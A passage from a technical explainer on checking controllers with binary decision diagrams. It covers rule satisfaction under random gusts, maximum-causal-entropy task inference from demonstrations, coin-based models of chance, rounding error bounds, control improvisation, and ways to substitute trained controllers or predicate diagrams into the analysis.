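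As with the controller's choices, the probability of satisfying the rule depends on what can influence an unknown coin. Suppose the first coin is fair, the second has an unknown bias, and the rule is "the coins are equal". If the second coin has the same bias whatever the first one shows, the probability is exactly 1/2, because a bias that makes a match more likely in one case makes it equally less likely in the other. If the bias may differ between the two cases, the probability could be anything from 0 to 1. The interval method gives 0 to 1 in both settings, because it doesn't track that the two intervals come from the same coin. Liell-Cock and Staton name every unknown bias, so a programmer has to state whether two coins share one. Taking the minimum at coin bits is the most pessimistic version, in which each coin can depend on the entire history.

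Conditional questions can defeat the simple pass altogether. An engineer might want to know the best success rate among runs in which a sensor gave certain readings, leaving the other runs out of the count. Gürtler and Kaminski give a small example of what goes wrong. A fair coin decides between two situations. In one, every run counts and succeeds with probability 0.75. In the other, the controller has two options:

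- With option A, the run counts with probability 0.5, and if it counts, it succeeds with probability 0.5.
- With option B, both probabilities are 0.05.

Over all the runs that count, B has a higher success rate than A (0.717 versus 0.667), even though A is clearly better at that decision alone. B does badly almost every time, but nearly all of its bad runs don't count. A bottom-up pass that keeps one success rate per node would choose A because it doesn't account for the other situation. Gürtler and Kaminski therefore turn the diagram into a decision process and pass it to Storm, a probabilistic model checker that uses a different algorithm for conditional probabilities.

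### An agent that is only partly rational

People who demonstrate a task don't act at random, and they don't act perfectly either. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia needed a model of an agent in between. They give satisfaction a reward θ, which they call the rationality coefficient, and give a violation 0. Coin bits still take the average. Action bits take the softmax of their branches:

softmax(x, y) = ln(eˣ + eʸ)

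In machine learning, "softmax" more often means the probabilities that go with this formula. The agent picks each action with a probability proportional to e raised to that action's value. The paper's equations are correct here, but a sentence in section 3.5 mistakenly assigns the softmax to the chance nodes and the average to the decision nodes.

The formula comes from the principle of maximum causal entropy, which Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia take from earlier work by Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey. Many controllers can satisfy a rule with a probability of, say, 0.8. The principle is to predict with the controller whose actions are least predictable given what the agent has seen so far, to avoid assuming anything beyond that success rate. Entropy measures the unpredictability, and "causal" means that an action can't depend on later events.

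For one decision, the calculation is short. Let the two actions have values x and y, and let the agent choose the second with probability p. Its expected value plus its entropy is

(1 − p)x + py − p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

The expression is largest when ln(p/(1 − p)) = y − x, so p = eʸ/(eˣ + eʸ). Substituting this p gives ln(eˣ + eʸ), the softmax. The value at the root is therefore θ times the probability of satisfying the rule, plus the total entropy of the agent's actions.

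The entropy makes skipped tests a problem. When a diagram skips a bit, both branches have the same value α. The average, maximum and minimum of α and α are all α, so the earlier passes could ignore skipped tests. The softmax is different:

softmax(α, α) = ln(2eᵃ) = α + ln 2, where a stands for α in the exponent.

Each skipped action bit therefore adds ln 2, about 0.693, and k of them add k ln 2. The ln 2 is the entropy of a free choice between two equally good actions, which the agent still makes even though it doesn't affect the verdict. A skipped coin adds nothing because the entropy in the formula covers only the agent's actions, not the wind.

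Counting runs has the same difficulty. Kimmig and colleagues show that a pass can ignore a missing variable if the weights of its two values add up to the neutral element for multiplication, which is 1 for ordinary numbers. Probabilities meet this condition because p + (1 − p) = 1, but counts don't because 1 + 1 = 2. A program that counts the satisfying runs in the corridor diagram without doubling for each skipped bit gets five, the number of paths to "true", instead of the correct ten.

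Here is the softmax pass for the corridor with θ = 2:

| Node | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (c₂) | average of 2 and 0 | 1 |
| 4 (a₂) | softmax of 1 and 2 | 2.313 |
| 3 (c₁, after moving right) | average of 2 + ln 2 and 2.313 | 2.503 |
| 2 (c₁, after staying) | average of 2.313 and 0 + ln 2 | 1.503 |
| 1 (a₁) | softmax of 1.503 and 2.503 | 2.816 |

At the root, moving right is worth 1 more than staying, so the agent moves right first with probability e/(1 + e), or about 0.73. The difference is also 1 at node 4, so the agent moves right with the same probability if it is in cell 1 at the second step. Another pass, weighted by these action probabilities, gives a probability of about 0.80 that the agent satisfies the rule. This is consistent with the root's value of 2.816, which is 2 × 0.798 plus an entropy of 1.220.

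In this diagram, the correction does not affect the agent's behavior. Whether the robot first stays or moves right, it has an even chance of reaching a point where its second action no longer matters, so the correction adds the same amount to both options. Vazquez-Chanlatte reports that leaving out the correction made no qualitative difference to his thesis experiments either, and suggests omitting it if that makes the program simpler.

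That advice is not safe in general. It fails for the rule "press the button at least once in two steps", again with θ = 2. Pressing at the first step satisfies the rule, so the diagram skips the second action. With the correction, the agent presses at the first step with probability 0.64. Without it, the probability falls to 0.47, so the agent is slightly more likely to wait, even though waiting can only lower its chance of satisfying the rule.

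The coefficient θ controls how competent the agent is. At θ = 0, the corridor agent acts at random and satisfies the rule with probability 0.625. As θ grows, the softmax approaches the maximum and the probability approaches 1. Since the probability never falls as θ rises, a program can find the θ for any achievable success rate by bisection, with one or two passes over the diagram per step. A success rate of 0.9 in the corridor needs a θ of about 3.74.

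### Scoring tasks by how well they explain demonstrations

Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia developed this method to infer which specification a demonstrator was trying to satisfy. They start with a few recorded runs, not labeled as successes or failures, and a list of candidate specifications. For each candidate, they build the diagram, fit θ, and calculate how probable the recorded runs would be if an agent with that goal had produced them.

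Recordings usually show positions instead of coin flips, so the program first looks for coin results that would have produced each observed move. The probability of a run is then the product of the agent's action probabilities and the environment's probabilities. The environment's probabilities are the same for every candidate, so they cancel when comparing candidates.

Suppose someone gives five demonstrations in the corridor. In four of them, the robot moves right, a gust blows it back to cell 1, and it moves right again. In the fifth, a gust blows the robot back after it moves right, it stays in cell 1, and a second gust pushes it into the hazard. The demonstrator succeeded 80 percent of the time, which fits θ = 2. Under the corridor rule, the two actions in a successful run have probability 0.73 × 0.73, or 0.53, compared with 0.25 for random actions. Each successful run therefore adds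 ln(0.53/0.25), about 0.76, to the score. The failed run has probability 0.73 × 0.27, or 0.20, and subtracts 0.24. The total is 2.8, so the rule makes these demonstrations about 16 times as probable as random behavior does. The failure lowers the score only slightly, because an agent that usually chooses well will sometimes choose badly or be unlucky.

The published experiment used six demonstrations on the grid with lava, water and recharging points. In one, the robot kept slipping to the left and couldn't dry off in time. Each score below is the logarithm of the demonstrations' probability under a specification, relative to random actions.

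| Specification | Relative log likelihood |
|---|---|
| Accept every run | 0 |
| Avoid lava | −22 |
| Eventually recharge | 5 |
| Don't recharge while wet | −10 |
| Avoid lava and recharge | 4 |
| Avoid lava and don't recharge while wet | −2 |
| Recharge, but not while wet | 15 |
| All three rules (the true task) | 27 |

The true task scored highest, even though one of the six demonstrations violated it and was not labeled as a violation. Its lead of 12 over the runner-up means the demonstrations are about 160,000 times as probable under the true task. The runner-up leaves out the lava rule. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia note that the suboptimal demonstrations that stay out of the water look more attractive under this specification.

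A specification can score below zero even if the demonstrator obeyed it. At least five of the six runs avoided the lava, yet "avoid lava" alone scored far worse than no rule. This is probably because an agent with no other goal would have little reason to head for a recharging point and might well stay farther from the lava than the demonstrator did.

The order of events also matters in a smaller test, which used one failed demonstration, a horizon of 15 steps and an assumed success rate of 0.9. The causal model gave the full task more than three times the relative likelihood of "avoid lava", "recharge" or no rule. An earlier method from 2018, which lets the predicted agent's actions depend on future slips, scored the full task at −3.17, below "recharge" at −3.16 and "avoid lava" at −2.83. An agent that could foresee the slip would have avoided it, so under that model the failure counts heavily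 against the full task, even though it is the true one.

These results come from toy grids and a handful of specifications that the researchers chose themselves. The method only compares candidate specifications it is given. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia left the search for likely ones to future work. They also left open how to set prior probabilities, which they consider essential when there are only one or two demonstrations.

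The experiment infers a demonstrator's task and does not include a trained controller. A score of 27 means that a task explains six recordings well, assuming the demonstrator behaved roughly like a softmax agent. The softmax controller is itself a prediction that the program computes from the rule, like the best and worst controllers. For a neural network already trained to steer the corridor robot, the passes so far establish only that its probability of satisfying the rule is between 0.25 and 1.

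## Must the dynamics be deterministic?

No, but it is easy to see why people might think so. The run diagram is built from a transition function that returns exactly one next state, and an earlier version of the method really did depend on a world without chance. "Deterministic" can mean three different things here:

- The world has no randomness, so the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state. The corridor is not like this, because a gust may or may not come.
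- The next state is a deterministic function of the state, the action and the coin bits. The corridor is like this, because only one next cell is possible for a given cell, action and coin.
- The controller is deterministic, so it always picks the same action after the same history. The lazy robot does this, but the softmax agent does not.

The method needs only the next state to be a function of the state, the action and the coin bits. Otherwise, two runs with identical bits could get different verdicts, and no Boolean function of the bits could represent the rule. The world and the controller can each be random or deterministic. *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games* (2024) notes that agents can randomize even when the dynamics are deterministic. For example, a robot in a windless corridor could toss a coin to decide whether to move.

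### The older method and its lucky agents

The method's predecessor, presented in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, NeurIPS 2018), inferred tasks using the principle of maximum entropy rather than maximum causal entropy. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia later wrote that maximum entropy is suitable only if the dynamics are deterministic or the agent fixes all its actions in advance. The 2018 paper did not state this restriction. Its abstract describes an agent in a stochastic environment, and the paper presents its formula for the probability of a run as an approximation.

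The formula uses the demonstrator's success rate p and the success rate r of random actions. It takes the probability of the run under random actions and multiplies it by

- p/r if the run satisfies the specification
- (1 − p)/(1 − r) if the run violates it.

In the corridor, r is 0.625. For a demonstrator that always succeeds, p is 1, so the formula gives each of the ten satisfying runs a probability of 1/10 and the other six a probability of 0. In three of the ten, the robot stays in cell 1 at the first step and no gust comes. Under the formula, then, a perfect demonstrator stays 30 percent of the time and never meets a gust when it stays. No real controller could do this, because half of those stays would end in the hazard.

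We can interpret this prediction as assuming either that the wind favors the robot or that the robot knows the wind in advance. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the same error as an exchange in which the predicted agent can give up a reward of ln 2 (about 0.69) to obtain an outcome that has probability 1/2. If the reward for success is large enough, the model predicts that the lucky outcome is almost certain.

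The problem arises because the formula assigns probabilities to whole runs. In a real process, a run's probability must be the product of the action probabilities and the environment's true outcome probabilities. *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games* explains that the distribution with the most entropy over whole runs need not have this form. With deterministic dynamics, the problem disappears because each action has only one possible outcome, which leaves no outcome probabilities to distort. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the original derivation as rigorous for deterministic dynamics but heuristic for stochastic ones.

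Counting the environment's randomness as entropy can also distort the agent's preferences. Suppose an agent has no task and two actions, one with a single outcome and one with two. Spreading probability evenly over the three possible runs makes the agent choose the unpredictable action two-thirds of the time. According to *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), causal entropy removes the bonus for unpredictability, which would otherwise attract agents to places with erratic outcomes. The 2018 formula avoids this particular fault by starting from the probability of each run under random actions.

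### Why one failure misled the older method

The two models also assign credit differently, as the table shows for a corridor demonstrator who succeeds 80 percent of the time. Each number shows how much more or less probable a run is under the model than under random actions.

| Run | 2018 formula | Causal model |
|---|---|---|
| Right, gust, right, gust (satisfies the rule) | 1.28 | 2.14 |
| Stay, no gust, stay, no gust (satisfies the rule) | 1.28 | 0.29 |
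| Right, gust, stay, gust (violates the rule) | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| Stay, gust, then any action (violates the rule) | 0.53 | 0.54 |

The 2018 formula depends only on whether the run satisfied the rule, so a careful robot and a lucky one get the same credit. Under the causal model, which depends on the robot's choices, two lucky stays count as evidence against the rule even though the run satisfied it, and a failure counts less heavily against the rule if it began with a sensible move than if it began with a mistake.

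This explains the earlier comparison on a single failed demonstration, in which the causal model ranked the full task first and the 2018 method ranked it last. Judging by the scores, the demonstration violated all three candidates ("avoid lava", "recharge" and the full task). For a violating run, the 2018 formula depends only on p and r. The comparison fixed p at 0.9 for every candidate, so the specification that random actions satisfy least often had to score lowest. The full task includes the other two requirements, so random actions can't satisfy it more often than either of them, and the 2018 formula could not have ranked it above them, however purposeful the demonstrator's actions looked.

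The published scores of −2.83, −3.16 and −3.17 seem to be base-2 logarithms, although the paper doesn't specify the base. With natural logarithms, the formula can't give a score below ln 0.1 (about −2.30). With base 2, random actions would avoid lava in about 29 percent of runs, recharge in 11 percent, and complete the full task in 10 percent, which is at least plausible.

The 2018 method already used decision diagrams. To find r, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues encoded the dynamics, the robot's color sensor and the specification in a BDD, counted the satisfying assignments, and divided by the total. Each count took 0.4 seconds on average. Their program searched 930 candidate specifications in about 95 seconds and needed only 172 counts, because it used the implications between specifications. From five demonstrations, it recovered the rule against recharging while wet.

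Because the 2018 program only counted, its diagrams did not need a causal order. A footnote in the paper suggests the main idea for handling chance, which is to add variables to each transition so that the number of satisfying assignments is proportional to the transition's probability.

### Building chance from fair coins

Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia state this idea formally as the random-bit model. Let δ(s, a, s′) be the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The random-bit model approximates these dynamics with q coins and error ε if there is a function δ̂ that takes a state, an action and q bits and returns one next state, such that

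|δ(s, a, s′) − Pr(δ̂(s, a, c) = s′)| ≤ ε

for every s, a and s′. Here c stands for q independent flips of a fair coin. The function δ̂ is deterministic, and all the randomness is in its input. In *A Model Counter's Guide to Probabilistic Systems*, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Rabe and Seshia (2019) trace this approach to John von Neumann's work on random digits.

The grid robot's slip probability of 1/32 is an easy case because five coins can represent it exactly, so the error ε is zero. We read the coins' 32 equally likely patterns as the binary numbers from 0 to 31. The robot slips if the number is 0, meaning all five coins show 0, and otherwise it moves as intended. For a slip probability of 3/32, the robot would slip if the number were less than 3. In general, the test "less than k" on n coins has probability k/2ⁿ.

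A probability of 1/3 is harder, because no power of 2 is divisible by 3. With ten coins, the nearest available value is 341/1,024, which is too small by about 0.0003. We can instead flip two coins, discard the pattern 11, and let one of the three remaining patterns stand for the event. This gives exactly 1/3, as long as the program averages over the three valid patterns at that step.

Waiting until the end of the calculation to correct for discarded patterns can lead to the wrong choice of action. Suppose action A has four patterns, one of them invalid, and succeeds in two of the three valid ones. Action B has eight patterns, all valid, and succeeds in five. A is better because its success rate is 0.667 and B's is 0.625. But if the program counts A's invalid pattern as a failure, it compares 0.5 with 0.625 and chooses B.

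Random outcomes can depend on the robot's circumstances and on each other. If slips are more likely on wet tiles, δ̂ can compare the same five-bit number with a larger threshold there. If a gust makes another gust more likely at the next step, the state can include a bit for windy weather. Two robots in the same wind can share coins, which makes their outcomes correlated. The model does require known transition probabilities, or at least good approximations of them.

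A random-bit model can also represent a system without choices. In one example from *A Model Counter's Guide*, a drunken sailor walks on a pier with 11 planks. At each step, he moves forward with probability 2/6, moves back with probability 1/6, or stays where he is. The middle plank breaks if he visits it more than three times, and the probability that this happens within ten steps is about 0.42. *A Model Counter's Guide* reports that a BDD took about a minute to compute this, while an approximate model counter, a program that estimates the number of satisfying assignments, took about a second. The comparison is anecdotal, as the paper acknowledges, but it suggests that a BDD isn't always the best tool for a question that involves only counting. However, counting alone can't take a maximum over a controller's actions.

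### How much rounding can change the answer

When a probability doesn't fit the available coins exactly, the diagram describes slightly different dynamics. We can calculate how much this matters for a specification over τ steps.

Suppose each action in each state has at most k possible next states, and rounding changes each of their probabilities by at most ε. The absolute errors for one step then add up to at most kε. Both the original and rounded probabilities sum to 1, so the total increase equals the total decrease. Rounding therefore moves a total probability of at most kε/2 from some next states to others.

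Now replace the true dynamics with the rounded ones one step at a time, starting with the last. Each replacement changes the probabilities at only one step. From each possible next state, the rest of the run satisfies the specification with some probability between 0 and 1, so moving kε/2 of probability can't change the overall result by more than kε/2. After all τ replacements,

error ≤ τkε/2.

For ten steps, two possible next states and ε = 1/1,024, the limit is 10/1,024, or about 0.01. The argument holds for any controller, including one that randomizes or remembers the past, so the best and worst satisfaction probabilities can also change by at most this much.

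Similar results exist for more general comparisons between models. *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence* (2017) bounds how much the probabilities of finite runs can differ between models whose states match only approximately. *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (2024) applies this bound to the satisfaction probabilities of all finite-horizon properties. The finite horizon matters because small errors can accumulate forever. A lazy robot that never meets a gust is safe indefinitely, but one that meets a gust with probability 1/1,024 at each step will almost surely enter the hazard eventually.

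Rounding is more dangerous for yes-or-no questions. In the earlier example, gusts have a probability of 1/1,000 and the lazy robot occasionally breaks the two-step rule. With eight coins, the nearest multiple of 1/256 is zero, so the rounded model has no gusts. The diagram then wrongly shows that the robot can never break the rule, even though the numerical error is within the limit. To avoid this, the program should give every possible outcome at least one coin pattern, even if that makes the probabilities less accurate.

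The same problem affects rare failures. With a rounding limit of 0.01, an engineer cannot tell whether a failure has a probability of one in a million or one in a thousand.

### The price of more coins

With two possible outcomes and q coins, rounding each probability to the nearest multiple of 1/2^q gives an error of at most 1/2^(q+1). Keeping the total error below 0.001 over ten steps requires 13 coins per step. Each extra coin halves the error, so doubling the horizon requires only one more coin per step.

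The upper limit on diagram size suggests that coins have a much larger effect, because it contains the factor 2^q. With ten coins per step instead of five, the grid robot's limit would be about 55 times as large, or 31,457,280 nodes for each monitor state. The proof includes this factor to allow for a transition function that requires every coin in the current step to be stored until the last one is read.

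A biased coin needs less memory. To test whether a number is less than k, the diagram reads the most significant bit first and stops once the answer is known. For the 1/32 slip, a single 1 rules it out. The comparison takes at most five tests, and fewer than two on average. At any point, the diagram only has to distinguish "slip", "no slip" and "not yet known", instead of 32 patterns.

This also works when an action has k possible next states, if we give each one an unbroken range of numbers. After any number of coin flips, there are at most k settled outcomes and k − 1 unsettled ranges, so 2k − 1 can replace 2^q in the bound. More coins then make the diagram longer but not exponentially wider. The order of the bits still matters, and a transition function that scatters each outcome over unrelated bit patterns may need much more space.

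A program could avoid the extra tests by using a single coin that lands heads with probability 1/32, since the bottom-up pass can take weighted averages. Fair coins are more convenient when the probabilities depend on the state, because the same few bits can represent a different bias in each state.

### When one simulation is enough

If the wind stops and the lazy robot always starts in cell 1, neither the world nor the controller is random, so exactly one run is possible for any horizon. Simulating that run shows whether it satisfies the rule, so building a diagram of all possible action sequences is unnecessary.

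This remains true however complicated the controller is. A neural network with billions of parameters still produces a single run if it starts from one known state, always chooses the same action in the same situation, and acts in a deterministic world. Checking it over a thousand steps takes a thousand evaluations of the network. The simulation must include any randomness in the software, and the result applies only to the start state that was checked.

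A diagram may be worth its cost when there are many possible runs:

- The system may have many start states. The diagram can begin with the bits of the start state and merge all those that lead to the same remaining problem. The pass then takes the average over those bits if the start is random, or the minimum if the rule has to hold from every start.
- Outcomes may be random. Even a fixed controller in the corridor faces 1,024 sequences of gusts in ten steps. Repeated simulation can estimate common failures well, but it struggles with rare ones. If a failure has a probability of one in a million, a thousand simulations have only about a 0.1 percent chance of finding it.
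- The environment may contain someone or something that chooses its own moves, such as another driver.

A diagram can also help in a deterministic world if the question is about controllers that nobody has built yet. There are still 2^τ sequences of τ binary actions, and one of them might satisfy the rule. But the agent can work out the whole future from its own actions, so a plan fixed in advance is as good as a controller that reacts. One satisfying run is therefore enough to show that a satisfactory controller exists, which was not true in the windy corridor.

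### Controllers that ought to be random

Sometimes an engineer wants a random controller even though the world is deterministic. In *Randomized Synthesis for Diversity and Cost Constraints with Control Improvisation*, Gittis, Vin and Fremont (2022) give the example of a patrolling security robot. An intruder could exploit a fixed route, even if the route meets the other requirements.

Choosing uniformly among all routes may not make a robot unpredictable enough. In an example from Gittis and colleagues, a million paths lead through a large room and a thousand through a small one. A robot that picks a path uniformly enters the large room 99.9 percent of the time, so an intruder who only cares about the room can predict the robot almost perfectly. They therefore let a designer require randomness over a chosen feature, such as the room, as well as over individual paths.

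This work belongs to control improvisation, a type of synthesis problem in which a hard constraint must always hold, a soft constraint must hold with at least a given probability, and a randomness constraint keeps the controller from being too predictable. In a random world, it is important to measure the controller's own randomness. For example, because of the gusts, a corridor robot that always moves right has four possible runs, each with probability 1/4. It meets the requirement that no run have a probability above 1/4, even though its actions are completely predictable.

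An earlier version of control improvisation used a requirement of this kind. *Entropy-Guided Control Improvisation* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Junges and colleagues, 2021) replaced it with causal entropy, which measures only the unpredictability of the controller's actions. The paper shows that the two approaches agree when the dynamics are deterministic, so they differ only when the dynamics are random, as with the 2018 inference method.

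### When the environment can choose

*Entropy-Guided Control Improvisation* also allows the environment to make choices. It models the system as a stochastic game in which the controller and the environment take turns choosing actions, and each action can have random results. The game reduces to a Markov decision process if the environment has no choices, and to a deterministic two-player game if nothing is random.

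The paper's main example is a delivery drone that a regulator wants to test. The regulator needs a second drone that flies nearby, never collides with the first, visits four houses within ten minutes with a probability of at least 0.8, and otherwise behaves as unpredictably as possible. The drone under test visits houses in order but may turn around, which makes it hard to model. Treating it as an opponent that can turn at any time forces the second drone to be so cautious that the test is poor. A fixed turning probability is more realistic, but estimating it reliably takes many tests. The game can combine both approaches by letting the environment choose a turning probability within a known range, possibly a different one in each state.

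To solve the game, the algorithm first joins it to a monitor and unrolls it to the horizon. It then works backward and removes every state from which the environment could force a violation of the hard constraint. What remains is a trade-off between succeeding and being unpredictable. In a game without an opponent, the softmax pass finds the best compromises, with the rationality coefficient θ setting the balance. The corridor shows how this works:

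| Rationality θ | Probability of satisfying the rule | Entropy of the actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.625 | 1.39 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 1.22 |
| 3.74 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Approaching infinity | Approaching 1 | Approaching 0.35 |

A controller that never fails can still be partly random, because the robot's second action makes no difference if the robot is already in cell 2. The table shows that no controller can achieve both a success rate of 0.9 and an entropy of 1.1.

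An opponent complicates this, because it can try to reduce either the controller's success rate or its entropy. The algorithm assumes at first that the opponent will make the controller as predictable as possible. If the opponent does something else, the controller may have more entropy than it needs, so it can raise θ and use the surplus to succeed more often. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Junges and colleagues prove that if any controller can guarantee a given combination of success and entropy, a controller of this kind can too.

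The theory works on any finite game graph without cycles, so it doesn't depend on decision diagrams. A footnote mentions BDDs as a compact way to store such a graph. The experiments do use decision diagrams, with the same Python libraries as the inference method. The researchers tried the drone problem on grids from 4 × 4 to 7 × 7, with horizons of 6 to 18 steps. The diagrams seemed to grow linearly with the horizon, and the time needed to estimate the trade-off seemed to grow linearly with the size of the game graph.

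The paper also gives sizes for one larger case, an 8 × 8 grid with a horizon of 18. The BDD had 505,100 nodes and the compressed game graph had 6,861, probably because the BDD needs a separate test for each bit of a move. Multiplying the factors the paper lists for a direct encoding (64² positions for the two drones, 36 turns and 32 monitor states) gives a size of about 4.7 million, so the BDD is about nine times smaller than the direct encoding and the game graph is nearly 700 times smaller. The paper gives the direct encoding's size as about 37,000, which would make the BDD more than ten times larger than the encoding, but that figure seems to be an arithmetic mistake.

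These experiments produced new controllers rather than checking trained ones. The same kind of graph could check a trained controller, because fixing the controller's actions leaves only the opponent's choices and chance. The pass over the graph would then give the lowest probability of satisfying the specification that the opponent can force.

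## How does the learned controller enter the diagram?

One way to check a trained controller is to keep the diagram built from the rule, measure how often the controller picks each action at each node, and use those frequencies as weights in the bottom-up pass. This works for the lazy robot, which always stays. Each action bit takes the value of its 0 branch, and the root gets the value 1/4.

The same procedure can give a wrong answer for other controllers, because a reduced diagram merges situations that are equivalent for the rule, even though a controller may act differently in them.

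### One node, two histories

Suppose someone installs a lamp in the corridor that lights up if a gust comes at the first step. The lamp doesn't affect the robot's movement or the rule, so the diagram still has the same five tests. But a trained controller may have learned to respond to the lamp. The controller in this example moves right first, then stays if the lamp is lit and moves right again if the lamp is off.

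Two histories lead to node 4, where the robot is in cell 1 and makes its second choice. After "stay, no gust" the lamp is dark, and after "right, gust" it is lit. The controller would move right in one case and stay in the other, so the node alone doesn't determine the action. If a program assigns staying a probability of 1/2 at node 4, the node's value is the average of 1/2 and 1, which is 3/4. Node 3's value is then the average of 1 and 3/4. Since the controller always moves right first, the program's answer is 0.875.

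The true probability is 0.75. This controller never stays at the first step, so it reaches node 4 only with the lamp lit, and then it always stays. Half the time, no gust comes at first and the robot is safe in cell 2. The other half, the robot stays in cell 1 and survives with probability 1/2. Watching the controller for longer would not have exposed the mistake, because its overall frequency of staying at the second step is 1/2. The relevant frequency is how often it stays in runs that reach node 4, which is 1.

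Correct weights exist for every controller. The weight at each action node is the fraction of runs reaching that node in which the controller picks 1. In a causal order, these weights give the correct share of runs at every node, including the share that ends in "true". Every run reaches the root, so the share there is correct. If the share reaching an action node is correct, the weight divides it correctly between the branches. A coin divides its share evenly because the coin doesn't depend on what happened before.

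Finding the weights is the hard part, because it requires separating the histories that the diagram merged, then working out how often the controller reaches a node with each history and what it does next. The weights also depend on the probability p of a gust. Suppose the controller tosses a fair coin for its first action and then follows the lamp. It then stays on a fraction p of its visits to node 4. An engineer who measures a weight of 1/2 in a corridor where p is 1/2 and reuses it where p is 0.1 gets 0.925 instead of the correct 0.945, even though the controller is the same.

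This problem can also arise without a lamp. Two corridors might differ only in the color of their walls. The rule doesn't depend on wall color, so the diagram merges them, but a neural network with a camera might have learned to move right between red walls and stay between blue ones. Using the frequencies directly is safe only if the controller behaves the same way after every history that leads to a given node. The best and worst controllers from the earlier passes do, because the program picks one action per node.

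### Substituting the controller for its actions

The remedy is to replace the action bits with the controller's own function before calculating any probabilities. Once the controller is fixed, each action depends only on what it has observed, and that depends only on the start state and the coins. For the two-step corridor, the robot breaks the rule if

(not a₁ and c₁) or (not (a₁ and not c₁) and not a₂ and c₂).

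Substituting three different controllers gives three different functions:

| Controller | a₁ | a₂ | The rule holds if | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always stays | 0 | 0 | no gust comes at either step | 0.25 |
| Follows the lamp | 1 | not c₁ | gusts don't come at both steps | 0.75 |
| Always moves right | 1 | 1 | (always) | 1 |

The new diagrams have coin bits but no action bits. The first two have two tests each, and the last is the single end node "true". If the robot can start in several places, the diagram also has bits for the start state. Merging is now harmless, because two histories share a node only if the same later coins lead to the same verdict under this controller.

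A program can also substitute the controller into the finished five-test diagram. The result is the same as substituting it into the formula, because the two represent the same function. Substitution separates merged histories again wherever the controller treats them differently, so merging alone loses no information, and the mistake was to put a single number on a merged node.

For a long horizon, it is easier to connect the controller to the dynamics and the monitor first. This gives one step of the whole system with coins as its only input, and the program can copy that step as many times as necessary. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia compute their own controller from the rule and never insert a trained one, but their argument about messages between boxes carries over. It gives the limit

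size ≤ τ · q · 2^q · |S| · |M| · |C|,

where |C| is the number of memory states the controller has. The number of actions has dropped out because the state and the controller's memory determine the action.

This limit does not depend on how complicated the controller's function is. A network with a billion parameters and no memory has |C| = 1, just like the lazy robot. The function's complexity matters during construction, because the limit on the time a substitution takes is proportional to the size of the largest input diagram, which may now be the controller's.

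The new diagram is valid for only one controller, so the engineer has to build another after retraining the controller. The engineer still needs the rule's own diagram to find out whether a different controller would have done better.

If a controller randomizes, its own coin bits go where its action bit used to be. Suppose a robot moves right with probability 3/4 at each step. With two fair coins per step, it can move right unless both show 0. It then satisfies the corridor rule with probability 0.8125. Each step needs fresh coins unless the controller draws once and reuses the result. Probabilities that the coins can't represent exactly need rounding, as they do for the wind.

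Many learned controllers randomize their actions only during training. In *Differentiable Weightless Controllers*, Kresse and Lampert (2025) train with soft actor-critic, which draws each action from a normal distribution during training and always takes the mean afterward. The two versions of the controller can have different probabilities of breaking a rule, so it is important to substitute the one that will run.

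### Tables, trees and predicate diagrams

The simplest learned controller is a table with an action for every state. If we number the states in binary, each action bit is a Boolean function of the state bits.

Any controller that can encounter only a few situations can be turned into a table by evaluating it in each one. On the 8 × 8 grid, a memoryless network whose only input is the current position needs 64 evaluations, regardless of the network's size. The table reproduces the network exactly as long as the software always gives the same output for the same input. A robot with 30 yes-or-no features would need over a billion evaluations, so the analysis has to use the controller's internal structure instead.

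A decision tree is close to a decision diagram. Its inner nodes test conditions such as "the temperature is at most 19", and its leaves are actions. But a BDD tests single bits, so checking that one condition takes at least five tests, according to *Explaining Control Policies through Predicate Decision Diagrams* (Chakraborty, Dubslaff and colleagues, 2025). A diagram can also share repeated parts, which a tree can't.

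A predicate decision diagram combines features of decision trees and binary decision diagrams (BDDs). Its nodes test predicates, which are yes-or-no questions, in a fixed order, and the usual BDD rules for merging and deleting nodes apply. To build such a diagram from a table, Chakraborty and colleagues learn a decision tree that reproduces the table exactly, treat each of its predicates as a Boolean variable, build a BDD over those variables, and look for a better variable order.

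This can leave branches that no state could follow. If a diagram tests whether x > 2 and then whether x > 0, no state can pass the first test and fail the second, but a BDD program doesn't rule out that branch because it treats the two tests as unrelated bits. The next stage uses a solver to find and remove such branches. In the experiments, this reduced the largest diagram from 496,033 nodes to 73,139.

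The last stage exploits states that the original table doesn't list. Since no action is specified for them, the program may choose whatever makes the diagram smallest. Here are the final sizes for five of the 25 controllers, counting decision nodes only:

| Controller | States | BDD over single bits | Decision tree | Predicate diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| firewire_abst | 610 | 51 | 12 | 12 |
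| 10rooms | 26,244 | 1,102 | 8,648 | 344 |
| exploding-blocksworld | 76,741 | 39,436 | 2,490 | 3,635 |
| pnueli-zuck | 303,427 | 59,217 | 85,685 | 72,192 |
| traffic_30m | 16,639,662 | 4,522 | 6,286 | 2,350 |

The predicate diagrams are on average 77 percent smaller than the bit-level BDDs and 16 percent smaller than the trees. The average for trees depends heavily on 10rooms, where the tree is 25 times as large as the diagram. Without that case, the diagrams are on average only about 4 percent smaller. Nine of the 25 diagrams are larger than the corresponding tree.

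These sizes are encouraging, especially for the traffic controller, which fits over 16 million states into 2,350 nodes. But all 25 controllers came from synthesis tools, which calculate a controller from a model. The experiments include no sizes for neural networks, whose decisions may be less regular. Six of the controllers are permissive, so they allow several actions in some states. To check one of these, a program has to leave the choice among those actions in the run diagram and take the minimum over it.

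Using a predicate diagram for verification may cause two problems. The program has to translate each question back into bits to connect it to the dynamics, which may undo some of the saving. The smaller diagram may also choose different actions from the tree it came from in unlisted states. That is fine if the robot never reaches those states, but the check has to establish whether it does.

A single tree is often too crude for a difficult task. Ensembles such as those Schubert and Höller check add up the outputs of many trees, which makes the function harder to encode.

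### Networks made of bits

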